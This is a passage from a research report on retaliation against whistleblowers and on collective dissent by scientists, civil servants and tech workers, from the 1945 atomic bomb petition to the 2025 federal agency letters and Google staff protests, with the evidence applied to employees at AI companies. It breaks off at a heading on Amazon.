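The people in these experiments did not face the risk of punishment that dissenters in a company can face. The authorities charged none of the protesters at the 2017 and 2018 marches, and the canvassers were doing what their party wanted. Neither group had an employer who could pick someone from a list of names to dismiss. The closest case to an early dissenter under threat arose by chance. A Hong Kong bookseller whom the mainland authorities had detained was due to lead the 2016 march, but withdrew that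 morning because he feared for his safety. Organisers had expected 100,000 people, and about 26,000 came. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that his withdrawal may explain the low turnout, though the organisers could also have been too optimistic.

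## Surveys and records of what happens to whistleblowers

Estimates of how often employers retaliate against whistleblowers range from about 8% to 84%, largely because researchers counted different groups of people.

### Who is in each count

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading roughly 800 news articles about each. Employees exposed 27 of the frauds, and in ten of those cases they stayed unnamed. In 14 of the other 17 cases (82%), the employee said that the company had fired them, driven them to quit or substantially changed their duties. With only 17 cases, one different outcome would change that rate by about six percentage points.

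*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a larger sample of up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. According to their lawsuits, companies fired more than a third of them and harassed about 16%. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation.

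The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe published another widely cited study in 1999. Rothschild explained in India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* that she built her sample from the phone numbers of people who had made nearly 1,000 calls to one man. The sample included 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had observed wrongdoing and said nothing.

General staff surveys also reach people whose reports never made the news. The best known is the Global Business Ethics Survey, formerly a US survey under another name. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2021) runs it and asks employees whether they have seen misconduct, whether they reported it and whether they believe they then suffered retaliation. Jaclyn Jaeger reports the worldwide results for 2023, and the CFA Institute summarises the US results for 2011. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes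 a survey of internal auditors, which found the lowest rate of retaliation.

| Source | People counted | Share who met retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* | 490 internal auditors who reported misconduct | About 8% |
| CFA Institute | US employees who reported misconduct, 2011 | 22% |
| Jaeger | Employees worldwide who reported misconduct, 2023 | 46% |
| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers | 57–67% |
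| India Environment Portal | 394 whistleblowers, mostly found through one contact | 69% (internal reports) and 84% (external reports) |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | 79% |
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees in 17 fraud cases | 82% |

The gap is wider than the table suggests, because the rates don't all measure the same harm. The 46% covers anything an employee considered retaliation, which could be a bad review or a snub, while Rothschild's figures count only people who lost their jobs.

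### Why public cases look worse

Retaliation makes a case more likely to become public. An employee whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has little reason to sue or call a journalist. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers punish 100 of them. If half of those 100 go public, but only 2% of the other 900 do, there will be 50 public cases with retaliation and 18 without. A researcher who worked from news reports of these cases would find a retaliation rate of 74%, when the true rate was 10%.

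Selection explains only part of the difference. Someone who exposes a large fraud probably does face a greater risk than someone who tells her manager about a padded expense claim, because exposing the fraud may send executives to prison, while reporting the claim threatens one colleague. The internal auditors are at the low end of the risk, since finding misconduct is part of their job.

A company's survey of its current employees can't reach anyone it has already dismissed. Results also depend on whether the percentage is of all employees or only of those who reported something. In a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY, 16% of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for making a report. That is well below 46% even though it includes harm to other people, presumably because many respondents had never reported anything.

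Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), the US retaliation rate doubled in two years, while the share of witnesses who reported misconduct rose to a record 69%, although fear of retaliation would be expected to reduce reporting. Reporting might have risen further without the retaliation, or employees may have become more willing to report both misconduct and retaliation.

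The staff survey figures of 22% and 46% are the better guide to *p*, the chance of punishment, for an AI employee who raises a concern with her manager, though the punishment may be mild. If she gives her name to a newspaper, she is more like the people in the lower half of the table. The comparison is still loose, because most of them alleged fraud or other wrongdoing, while many AI employees object to things that are legal.

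### What happens to their careers

After James Bingham exposed fraud at Xerox, his lawyer said Bingham would never get another job in corporate America. Another whistleblower in Dyck and colleagues' sample of fraud cases moved between five towns in ten years.

Dey and colleagues traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site and found less damage on average. The average person found a new job in about a year. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. But people whose careers had collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile on such a site.

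The researchers also compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3–8.6% lower, a difference of $5,500 to $6,500. The researchers estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but didn't move would appear to have lost nothing. They found no meaningful social harm, but they looked for it in divorces, legal records and traffic violations, which would not show whether former colleagues had cut off contact.

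*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by the same researchers, reports that most of the financial loss fell on rank-and-file employees and that managers did not appear to lose much. An engineer at an AI company might find work as easily as those managers did. However, the paper's estimates are based on neighbourhood income, which would not capture the loss of unvested shares. That loss could be far larger than a decade of the estimated income losses.

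### Inside or outside, named or anonymous, alone or together

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. The factors associated with intending to report differed from those associated with actually reporting, so data on real cases, though patchy, are more useful than data on intentions.

In Rothschild's sample, 84% of whistleblowers who reported to outsiders lost their jobs, compared with 69% of those who reported inside their organisation. This doesn't prove that external reporting raised the risk by 15 percentage points, since some people may go to a regulator because their employer has already dismissed them. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Employees seem to regard external reporting as more dangerous.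 *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry* (2020) surveyed 471 bank employees and found that fear of retaliation was the dominant predictor of external whistleblowing but not of internal whistleblowing.

Four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of them were later unmasked. The survey of auditors suggests that managers may be more likely to punish an anonymous reporter whose identity comes out than an open one. If so, whether anonymity is safer depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose an open complaint carries a 20% risk of punishment, and an anonymous one carries a 60% risk if the employer identifies the author and none if it doesn't. Anonymity is then safer only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. That chance could easily be higher on a small team where only two people ran a particular test.

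None of the rates in the table separates people who reported alone from people who reported with colleagues, the comparison that would most directly test whether there is safety in numbers. The case list in Dyck and colleagues shows one reason this comparison is difficult. Of the 17 cases with named whistleblowers, only one lists two people. Five of the ten unnamed cases involved several people, such as accounting staff at Cendant and unionised maintenance workers at the airline America West. The researchers recorded dismissals and other harms only for named employees, so the retaliation rate excludes most of the groups. Perhaps groups find it easier to stay unnamed, which would itself be a form of protection, or perhaps journalists don't list their members.

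There is also little evidence on whether the treatment of one whistleblower affects whether others come forward. In at least 67% of Beri and Baker's cases, the organisation had already had a whistleblower, and in at least 53% it later had another. Punishment evidently doesn't deter everyone permanently. But the median organisation had about 38,000 employees, so several whistleblowers over a few decades would not be surprising even if each punishment deterred many people.

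### When losing a job costs less

A study of unemployment insurance comes closest to showing that how much workers lose from retaliation affects how many of them report. Higher benefits lower the loss *L* for a worker fired for complaining, without changing the chance of punishment *p* or colleagues' coldness *S*. Workers don't choose the level of benefits, so if complaints rise after benefits do, the reason is unlikely to be only that braver people selected themselves into the sample.

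Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in these benefits. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints had some substance. The effects were concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where the researchers expected retaliation to be more likely. This pattern is consistent with fear of dismissal having kept employees quiet.

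According to a seminar summary of the study *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by an estimated 36.9%. The summary also states that the researchers ruled out the possibility that higher benefits had increased misconduct. The 36.9% figure is an extrapolation, because no government has ever removed the risk completely. If it is roughly right, the increase would be substantial but not overwhelming. Many silent employees may have other reasons for not complaining, such as loyalty to colleagues or doubt that anyone would act.

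Evidence from a cut in unemployment benefits supports the same conclusion. In 2013 North Carolina halved the maximum a jobless worker could receive from its regular programme, from about $14,000 to $7,000. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, examined how the cut affected sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They reasoned that if more victims were afraid to report, those who still did would have stronger cases. The share of charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30%, relative to states that had not made the cut. This inference assumes that harassment did not become more severe for some other reason.

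Law can lower *p* as well. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially after US states banned employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation. The study measured injuries rather than reports, so workplaces could have become safer either because workers complained more or because employers feared they would.

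Rewards also appear to matter. When appeals courts made False Claims Act suits more lucrative, the number of suits in the affected districts rose by 6.9%, according to Dey and colleagues. So people respond to both the financial risks and the rewards of reporting, but we can't assume the effects would be the same size at AI companies, because a few thousand dollars in benefits that means a lot to a warehouse worker would barely matter to an engineer who stands to lose $4 million in shares.

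### Asking people inside AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey, which it developed with Coventry University. The survey covers what concerns employees might raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels employees know about. AIWI has promised a report, but its description of the survey doesn't include results or the number of respondents.

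The respondents will not be a random sample, because they volunteer after AIWI recruits them, and employees who distrust their employer may be more interested in taking part. AIWI doesn't track internet addresses or require respondents to name their company. This anonymity may be necessary to get frightened people to answer, but it makes it harder to verify who they are. To catch impostors, AIWI checks how people arrived at the survey, looks for inconsistent answers and asks about details that only insiders should know.

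Companies can also obstruct this kind of research. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Academic work is at an early stage. Researchers at the University of Manchester have studied AI engineers' ability to act on ethical concerns and plan a larger survey of engineers in general, not specifically staff at the leading companies.

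People's predictions about whether they would report misconduct are no more reliable at work than in the laboratory. The compliance firm Ethisphere found that over 85% of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who witness it do (*When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*). Those who don't report it give fear of retaliation as their main reason.

### People whom no retaliation record counts

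The retaliation rates above leave out employees who stay silent out of fear. The 2011 US survey gives some idea of their number. Of every 1,000 workers, 450 had observed wrongdoing, and about 293 of those had reported it. About 64 of the reporters said they had suffered retaliation. Of the 157 or so who kept quiet, 46% cited fear of retaliation, which comes to about 72 people, slightly more than the number who said they had suffered it.

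Workers can be far more likely to stay silent when the subject is painful and the report is formal. Dahl and Knepper cite anonymous surveys in which at least 1 in 28 US workers reports sexual harassment each year, while only 1 in 11,000 files a charge with the commission. That is roughly one charge for every 390 people harassed.

Their figures also show how a retaliation rate can rise without employers punishing more people. Between 2000 and 2015, the share of harassment charges that involved retaliation grew from 52% to 72%, but the total number of charges fell by 37%, so the number involving retaliation fell by about 13%. Employers may have become more vindictive towards the people who still complained, or the threat of retaliation may have deterred everyone except those with the worst experiences from complaining.

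The same problem could make an intimidating AI company look tolerant. One company might have 50 open critics in a year and dismiss five of them, a retaliation rate of 10%. Another might have dismissed its only critic three years ago and had none since, so it would have no retaliation to record this year. A researcher would have to ask the second company's silent employees whether they are contented or afraid, and they would have to trust her enough to answer.

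## Past collective dissent by scientists, engineers and civil servants

Five disputes between 1945 and 2025 show what groups of dissenters asked for, what happened to them and whether colleagues spoke up later. Records of individual whistleblowers reveal little about people who object together, and these disputes help fill that gap.

### The atomic bomb petition, 1945

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme to build an atomic bomb. An early draft opposed using the bomb against Japan at that stage of the war, and 59 people signed it. Szilard then softened the request. The final version asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard.

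The signers gave their names to the government but not to the public. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had discouraged a colleague from circulating the petition there, so the Chicago signers couldn't learn how many of those assembling the bomb agreed with them.

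After the war the Army classified the petition as secret and warned Szilard that he could lose his job and be prosecuted if he published it. Groves kept him out of the government's atomic research. Some accounts say most of the other signers lost their weapons jobs too, but the wartime laboratories were shrinking anyway.

Manhattan Project scientists kept organizing after Hiroshima. Within months, they had founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and were lobbying against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Congress chose civilian control in 1946. The petition may have helped some of these scientists find one another, but Hiroshima probably mattered more, because it ended much of the secrecy that had kept them from speaking.

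### The Cambodia letter and the Dissent Channel, 1970

After President Nixon sent troops into Cambodia in the spring of 1970, about 250 employees of the State Department and related agencies signed a letter of protest to Secretary of State William Rogers. About 50 of them were Foreign Service officers, the department's career diplomats. The signers meant the letter to stay inside the government, but the press learned of it. Nixon telephoned a senior official, U. Alexis Johnson, during the night and told him to fire all the signers in the morning, but Johnson didn't fire them.

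The size of the group may have made the order harder to carry out, though Johnson might also have ignored it if it had covered only 25 people. The letter did not change the policy. US ground troops left Cambodia at the end of June, meeting a deadline Nixon had set during much larger protests on university campuses.

In 1971 the US State Department created the Dissent Channel, through which staff can send objections to the secretary's policy planners, who must reply. Its rules forbid retaliation. That April Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a message in which 20 American officials objected to US silence about killings by the Pakistani army. The Nixon administration removed him from his post.

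Staff kept using the channel anyway. In 2017 about 1,000 of them signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries, and his press secretary said they should accept the programme or go. The 1970 letter therefore led to more dissent. But colleagues elsewhere usually saw dissent messages only if somebody leaked them, so a confidential channel can make objecting safer and still do little to correct pluralistic ignorance.

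### Three engineers at BART, 1972

Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee were engineers at BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. They worried that the automatic train control system was unsafe and poorly tested, but their managers brushed off their memos. They took their concerns to members of the board without giving their names publicly, and one member passed a consultant's critical report to the newspapers. The board voted 10 to 2 to support management. Managers then worked out who was behind the report, although the engineers denied involvement, and BART fired all three in March 1972.

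In October, three weeks after the system opened, a train failed to stop at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. The California Society of Professional Engineers had asked the state legislature to investigate, and the legislature's analyst largely confirmed the engineers' criticisms. BART then had to run its trains with extra safeguards. The engineers got much of what they had asked for, but only after losing their jobs. They took about five to fourteen months to find full-time work.

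IEEE, the professional society for electrical engineers, filed a brief supporting their lawsuit in 1975, arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public. The three settled for a total of $75,000, partly because their earlier denials would have hurt them in court, so no judge ruled on IEEE's argument. IEEE gave them an award in 1978 and set up a procedure for supporting members in similar trouble. Later engineers could therefore expect more help, but there is no good count of how many more spoke up as a result.

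### The pledge against missile-defence money, 1985–1986

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, offered universities a great deal of research money. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept that money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including some 3,700 professors and more than half of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

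No signer is known to have lost a job over the pledge. Many had tenure, and the Pentagon did not employ them. It could still refuse them other grants. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1986 that he was free not to fund scientists who spoke out against the department's plans. But a physicist who had never wanted missile-defence money gave up very little by signing, which helps explain why thousands signed.

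The pledge failed to stop the programme. The missile-defence office had far more university proposals than it could pay for, so it could easily replace the scientists who refused. Congress gave Reagan less than he requested but still spent billions. The pledge made scientists' doubts highly visible, and opponents in Congress could cite it. The pledge is weak evidence about whether acting in large numbers protects employees from retaliation, because few signers had much to fear.

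### Letters from five federal agencies, 2025

Between 9 June and 25 August 2025, staff at five US federal agencies sent letters opposing the Trump administration's cuts and policy changes. They worked under the same president and the same free-speech law, and the advocacy group Stand Up for Science helped with several of the letters, but the agencies responded very differently from one another. These letters offer the closest comparison among the disputes in this section, although the agencies differed in other ways and staff at the later ones knew what had happened after the earlier letters.

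Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, went first with the Bethesda Declaration. It asked the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, to reinstate essential staff and restore grants that the NIH had delayed or ended for political reasons. At its release, 92 people had signed by name and about 250 anonymously. They modelled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 open letter against Covid lockdowns that Bhattacharya had helped to write, which made it awkward for him to punish them. Fortune (2025) reported that Jenna Norton, a lead organiser, had recently worn a mask at a senator's forum to hide her identity, but she signed the declaration by name.

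Publishing their names could give employees access to Bhattacharya as well as put them at risk. More than 475 NIH staff had signed by the time he met signers in July, but only the 45 current employees who had published their full names were invited, according to the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Rallying for Science* (2025).

On 13 November the agency put Norton on what it called non-disciplinary leave. The health department accused her of criticising the administration when she should have been working, according to the *NIH Vigils Newsletter 11/16/2025* (2025) from 27 UNIHTED, a group of current and former NIH workers. She returned after about six months. Most other signers suffered no reprisals, according to PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026). PEER supports public employees and is helping to represent dismissed staff at the Environmental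 Protection Agency (EPA).

The NIH signers got part of what they wanted, though mostly not because of their letter. The agency reinstated thousands of grants, often under court order, but a year later it had still not restored more than 1,000, according to Government Executive's *A year after sounding the alarm* (2026). It had also lost about a fifth of its workforce. In June 2026, 74 current and former staff published an update, 39 of them by name. The fall from more than 475 signers could reflect fear, but some employees had left, and others may have seen no point in a second letter.

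### How the EPA chose whom to punish

EPA staff released their Declaration of Dissent on 30 June 2025, accusing the administration of ignoring the agency's own science, misleading the public and promoting a culture of fear. *Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter* (Bogardus, 2025) reports, based on internal emails, that the next day an official sorted 215 names from the letter by colour and found that 160 belonged to current employees. When Stand Up for Science took the list down, officials recovered the names from an internet archive.

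On 2 July, an EPA lawyer advised against any punishment. He thought the letter was probably protected speech and that retaliation would bring lawsuits and "significantly increased publicity" (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning*). The agency put about 145 employees on leave the next day. Its head, Lee Zeldin, said the letter was full of misinformation and announced a "zero tolerance" policy for staff who undercut the administration's agenda. The EPA later described the lawyer's email as preliminary advice that did not apply to any particular signer.

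Officials searched the signers' work computers and required the signers to answer a survey about whether they had used government resources to view or sign the letter. Officials cleared some people and reprimanded others. The EPA's largest union estimated that the agency removed nine employees, dismissed six more who were on probation, and suspended over 50 for two weeks without pay. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), 22 senators put the number of dismissals at 20, including seven people on probation.

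About nine in ten of the current employees on the official's list were therefore put on leave, and between 9% and 13% lost their jobs. Acting as a group gave them almost no protection against leave, which the agency could order for everyone at once. It may have protected them more against dismissal, which is slower and which many federal employees can challenge.

Seven of the dismissed probationary employees say in lawsuits that the EPA picked them because they had no right of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. Most signers with stronger protection received a reprimand or a two-week suspension (Kaeding, 2026, *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings*). *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (Government Executive, 2025) gives a different explanation for the dismissals, that the employees held "public-facing" jobs. Union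 officials who signed have extra legal protection when they speak for colleagues, and they spent little or no time on leave.

If the probationers are right, the EPA ranked signers by how easily they could contest punishment. An AI company that did the same might punish contractors or new employees first, and a long list of signatures would do little to protect them.

Elin Betanzo, a drinking-water expert who sat part-time on an EPA advisory council, was among the people the agency suspended. According to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Betanzo v. EPA Complaint* (2026), she hesitated to criticise a proposed rule on water pollution because she hoped the EPA would take her back if she stayed quiet. Friends told her there was no chance of that. Believing she had little left to lose, she spoke out, and the EPA dismissed her in January 2026. Her account illustrates why a threat can deter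 people more before the employer carries it out than afterwards.

### Leave and reinstatement at FEMA

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) punished a smaller group just as quickly. On 25 August 2025, more than 190 current and former staff warned Congress in the Katrina Declaration that the administration's policies risked another disaster like Hurricane Katrina. They wanted FEMA to leave the Department of Homeland Security and become a Cabinet-level agency. Of the 36 who gave their names, 14 were current employees, and FEMA had put all 14 on indefinite paid leave by the next day.

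They returned to work in early December, and Lawyers for Good Government's *FEMA Whistleblowers Reinstated* (2025) announced that the reprisals had ended after the employees filed whistleblower complaints. But the department sent them home again after one day and blamed the reinstatement on officials who had acted without authority, according to iNFOnews' *FEMA workers who sounded alarm over nation's disaster preparedness reinstated*. The 14 went back in April 2026, after eight months. By then the department, which still included FEMA, had a new secretary. This suggests that the change of leadership mattered more than the complaints, though the complaints may have helped.

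One signer lost their job for "conduct unbecoming", according to a whistleblower group quoted in The New York Sun's *FEMA Reinstates Workers Who Signed a Letter Criticizing Agency Leadership*. At both FEMA and the EPA, the people known to have been punished were those whom officials could identify. The anonymous signers seem to have escaped punishment, but they relied on others to make the letters credible.

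### Whether the EPA's example silenced others

Staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, planned to publish a declaration on 14 July 2025 but postponed it indefinitely after the EPA suspensions, according to Chemistry World's *National Science Foundation employees' dissent declaration on 'indefinite hold'*. A more cautious letter appeared on 22 July. Staff sent it to a congressional committee as a whistleblower complaint, and the public version concealed signers' names, according to Zhang (2025), in *Hundreds of Science Agency Employees Criticize Changes Under Trump*. NASA staff had published their own declaration on 21 July. Neither agency disciplined anyone for signing.

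The suspensions therefore did not stop collective dissent at other agencies, but they may have made people less willing to give their names. The counts below date from around each letter's release and come from Eos, a science magazine, for the EPA and NSF, and from Scientific American (2025) for NASA.

| Letter | Date | Signers | Share who gave their names |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 9 June | about 340 | 27% |
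| EPA | 30 June | over 300 staff | about 55% |
| *EPA suspensions* | *3 July* | | |
| NASA | 21 July | 287 | 46% |
| NSF | 22 July | 149 | 32% |
| FEMA | 25 August | over 190 | 19% |

The share of signers who gave their names fell with each letter after the suspensions, which is consistent with a chilling effect. But only 27% of the NIH signers gave their names, and they signed before any agency had punished anyone, so agencies differed for other reasons. The counts also combine current and former staff, in proportions that vary between letters.

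Betanzo's complaint cites a survey of over 11,000 federal employees from late 2025. Only 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation, compared with 71.9% in a similar survey in 2024. At the EPA the figure was 3.5%. The complaint attributes this to the zero-tolerance policy, but confidence also fell sharply across the government, amid mass dismissals unrelated to the letters. The policy may explain part of the EPA's especially low figure.

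Six dismissed EPA employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025, and Betanzo and the seven probationers sued in June 2026. None of these cases seems to have produced a ruling on whether the punishments were lawful. In September 2026 a judge refused to halt the dismissal of three employees of Stars and Stripes, a military newspaper (CBS News, *Judge lets Pentagon move forward with firing Stars and Stripes journalists*). He found that two of them had probably given the interviews at issue as part of their jobs. That reasoning doesn't easily apply to the EPA signers, who say they signed as private citizens on their own time.

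The EPA's union sued the same month over the cancellation of its contract, claiming that the agency acted partly to make it easier to discipline the letter's signers (Wagner 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). If so, colleagues who never signed the letter also lost their contract partly because of it.

### Famous cases and a random sample

People remember these disputes because they were unusual. The BART engineers became a standard example in engineering ethics after a train ran off the track and seemed to prove them right. Textbooks rarely mention engineers who raise a false alarm and lose their jobs, or those whose managers quietly fix the problem. Szilard's petition is much better known than a separate one that 67 scientists signed that summer at Oak Ridge, another Manhattan Project site.

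Letters that people were too afraid to send are even harder to find. If the NSF declaration had stayed on hold, a leaked draft would be almost its only trace. The five letters of 2025 are a less selective sample than the older disputes because they include agencies that punished nobody, but they still leave out any agency where staff decided not to write.

*Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025) avoids the worst of this problem by using a random sample drawn from periods in which democracies were weakening. It records what people did inside the institutions that governments rely on. Refusing to cooperate had the highest success rate, at 67%, while speaking out succeeded 33% of the time. Activists who wanted to win over an institution did best with quiet diplomacy and relationship building. Institutions shifted less often when activists relied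 mainly on pressure than when there was no campaign at all.

These are correlations from fairly few cases. Officials may refuse orders mainly when the government already looks weak, which would make refusal seem more effective than it is. An elected government also differs from an employer that can hire replacements, as the missile-defence pledge showed. Still, the sample gives a reason to doubt that a public letter is usually insiders' most effective option, even though most of the famous cases involve letters. Employees who are hard to replace might achieve more by declining a specific task, but that would also make them easy to identify.

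| Dispute | Request | Signers and names | Punishment | Was the request met? | Later dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Don't bomb Japan before offering public terms | 70, named to the government only | Army threatened Szilard; Groves excluded him from atomic research | No | More, once the bomb was public |
| Cambodia letter, 1970 | Protest against the invasion | About 250, named internally | None; an official ignored Nixon's order to fire them | No | More, mostly through a confidential channel |
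| BART, 1972 | Fix and test the train controls | 3, at first anonymous | BART dismissed all 3 | Largely, after an accident | Unclear; professional support grew |
| Missile-defence pledge, 1985–1986 | Refuse the programme's money | About 6,500, named | None known; an official threatened to withhold grants | No | Unclear |
| NIH, 2025 | Restore grants and staff | Over 475, most of them anonymous | One organiser on leave for about six months | Partly, often by court order | An update with 74 signers |
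| EPA, 2025 | Reverse policies that undermined science and staff | Over 300 staff, about 170 named | About 145 on leave; 15–20 dismissed | No | Other agencies' letters continued, more cautiously |
| FEMA, 2025 | Make the agency independent and reverse cuts | Over 190, 36 named | 14 on leave for eight months; one reported dismissal | Mostly not | Unclear |

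## Employee protests at Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Many civil servants can appeal against a dismissal, but most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Even so, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each faced several staff protests since 2018, so we can look for signs that one protest affected the next.

### Google gives way, 2018

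In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. News reports revealed the contract in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The resignations lent weight to the signers' warning, published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), that Maven would damage Google's ability to compete for talent.

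On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million project, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected it to bring in $250 million a year eventually. Google then published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which it dropped in February 2025. Google isn't known to have punished anyone for signing the letter.

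This success may have encouraged the next protest. On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 employees and contractors in 50 cities walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment, including exit packages worth millions of dollars for executives accused of it. One of the seven organisers, the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, had also campaigned against Maven. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told staff they would have the support they needed to take part, so joining was fairly safe. A week later, as TechSpot noted, the company announced changes to its harassment policies. It also stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

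Some of the organisers say Google later retaliated against them. In April 2019 Whittaker told colleagues that Google had reassigned her and told her to stop her AI ethics research. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said managers had demoted her and told her to take medical leave although she wasn't ill. Their accounts appear in Insider Intelligence. Google denied retaliating, and its executives emailed Stapleton's colleagues to dispute the demotion.

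The complaints set off more protest. Roughly 10,000 employees watched the two women lead a meeting about retaliation, according to Fortune (2019), and hundreds joined a sit-in soon afterwards. Despite this support, both women had left Google by the end of July.

### Dismissals at Google, 2019–2021

On 25 November 2019 Google dismissed four software engineers who had been active in internal protests. Bergen and Eidelson (2019) reported that Google accused them of "clear and repeated violations" of data security policies and of opening documents unrelated to their jobs. In December it dismissed a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser pop-up reminding colleagues of their right to organise. Several of the five had criticised Google's work for the US border agency and its hiring of a consultancy known for fighting unions.

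The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labour law, eventually accused Google of dismissing all five illegally. One of them, Laurence Berland, settled privately in 2021. The other four settled on secret terms in 2022, more than two years after the dismissals, and none of them got their jobs back, according to VICE. In KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*, Berland said that companies make a "terrible miscalculation" when they fight back like this, but that they are probably right to expect a short-term win. A secret settlement two years later would do little to reassure a colleague who is deciding whether to speak up next month.

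The labour board issued its first complaint about these dismissals on 2 December 2020. On the same day Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, announced that the company had fired her. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying and said she would otherwise agree a leaving date. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment at once. It also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising the company.

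Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outsiders signed a letter supporting Gebru. Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to doubt their place at Google, and the company changed how it reviewed research and handled senior departures, but it did not rehire her. In February 2021 it dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had reportedly used a program to search her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

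The dismissals of 2019 evidently did not stop thousands of employees from signing a critical letter a year later. Anyone thinking of helping as Mitchell did, by collecting evidence, had more reason to fear retaliation than those who only signed.

### The Nimbus sit-ins, 2024

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. On 16 April 2024, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours (Alba and Love, 2024). In Sunnyvale, they sat in the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested about nine people in all.

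Google dismissed 28 employees within about a day of the protest. No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the protest, put the total at about 50 after a second round of dismissals the following week. National Review reported that Google would not confirm that figure. Either way, Google dismissed many more people than police had arrested. The company told Business Insider that it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that everyone it dismissed had directly taken part in disruption inside its buildings, but the group said that Google had also dismissed bystanders.

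Lam (2024) reports in *Google workers protest work with Israel* that about 80 employees protested outside the Sunnyvale offices that day. If Google's account is right, they could keep their jobs as long as they had stayed out of the disruption indoors, but the group's account would mean that even standing near a protest was risky.

Google also warned the employees who had not joined the protest. In a memo quoted by Gruber (2024), it told anyone who thought the company would overlook such conduct to "think again". Pichai wrote to staff, in a message published as *Building for our AI future*, that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The company kept the contract. Dismissed workers complained to the labour board, and a charge filed against Google that month was still open a year later, according to the NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024).

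### Amazon from the climate letter to the AI letter

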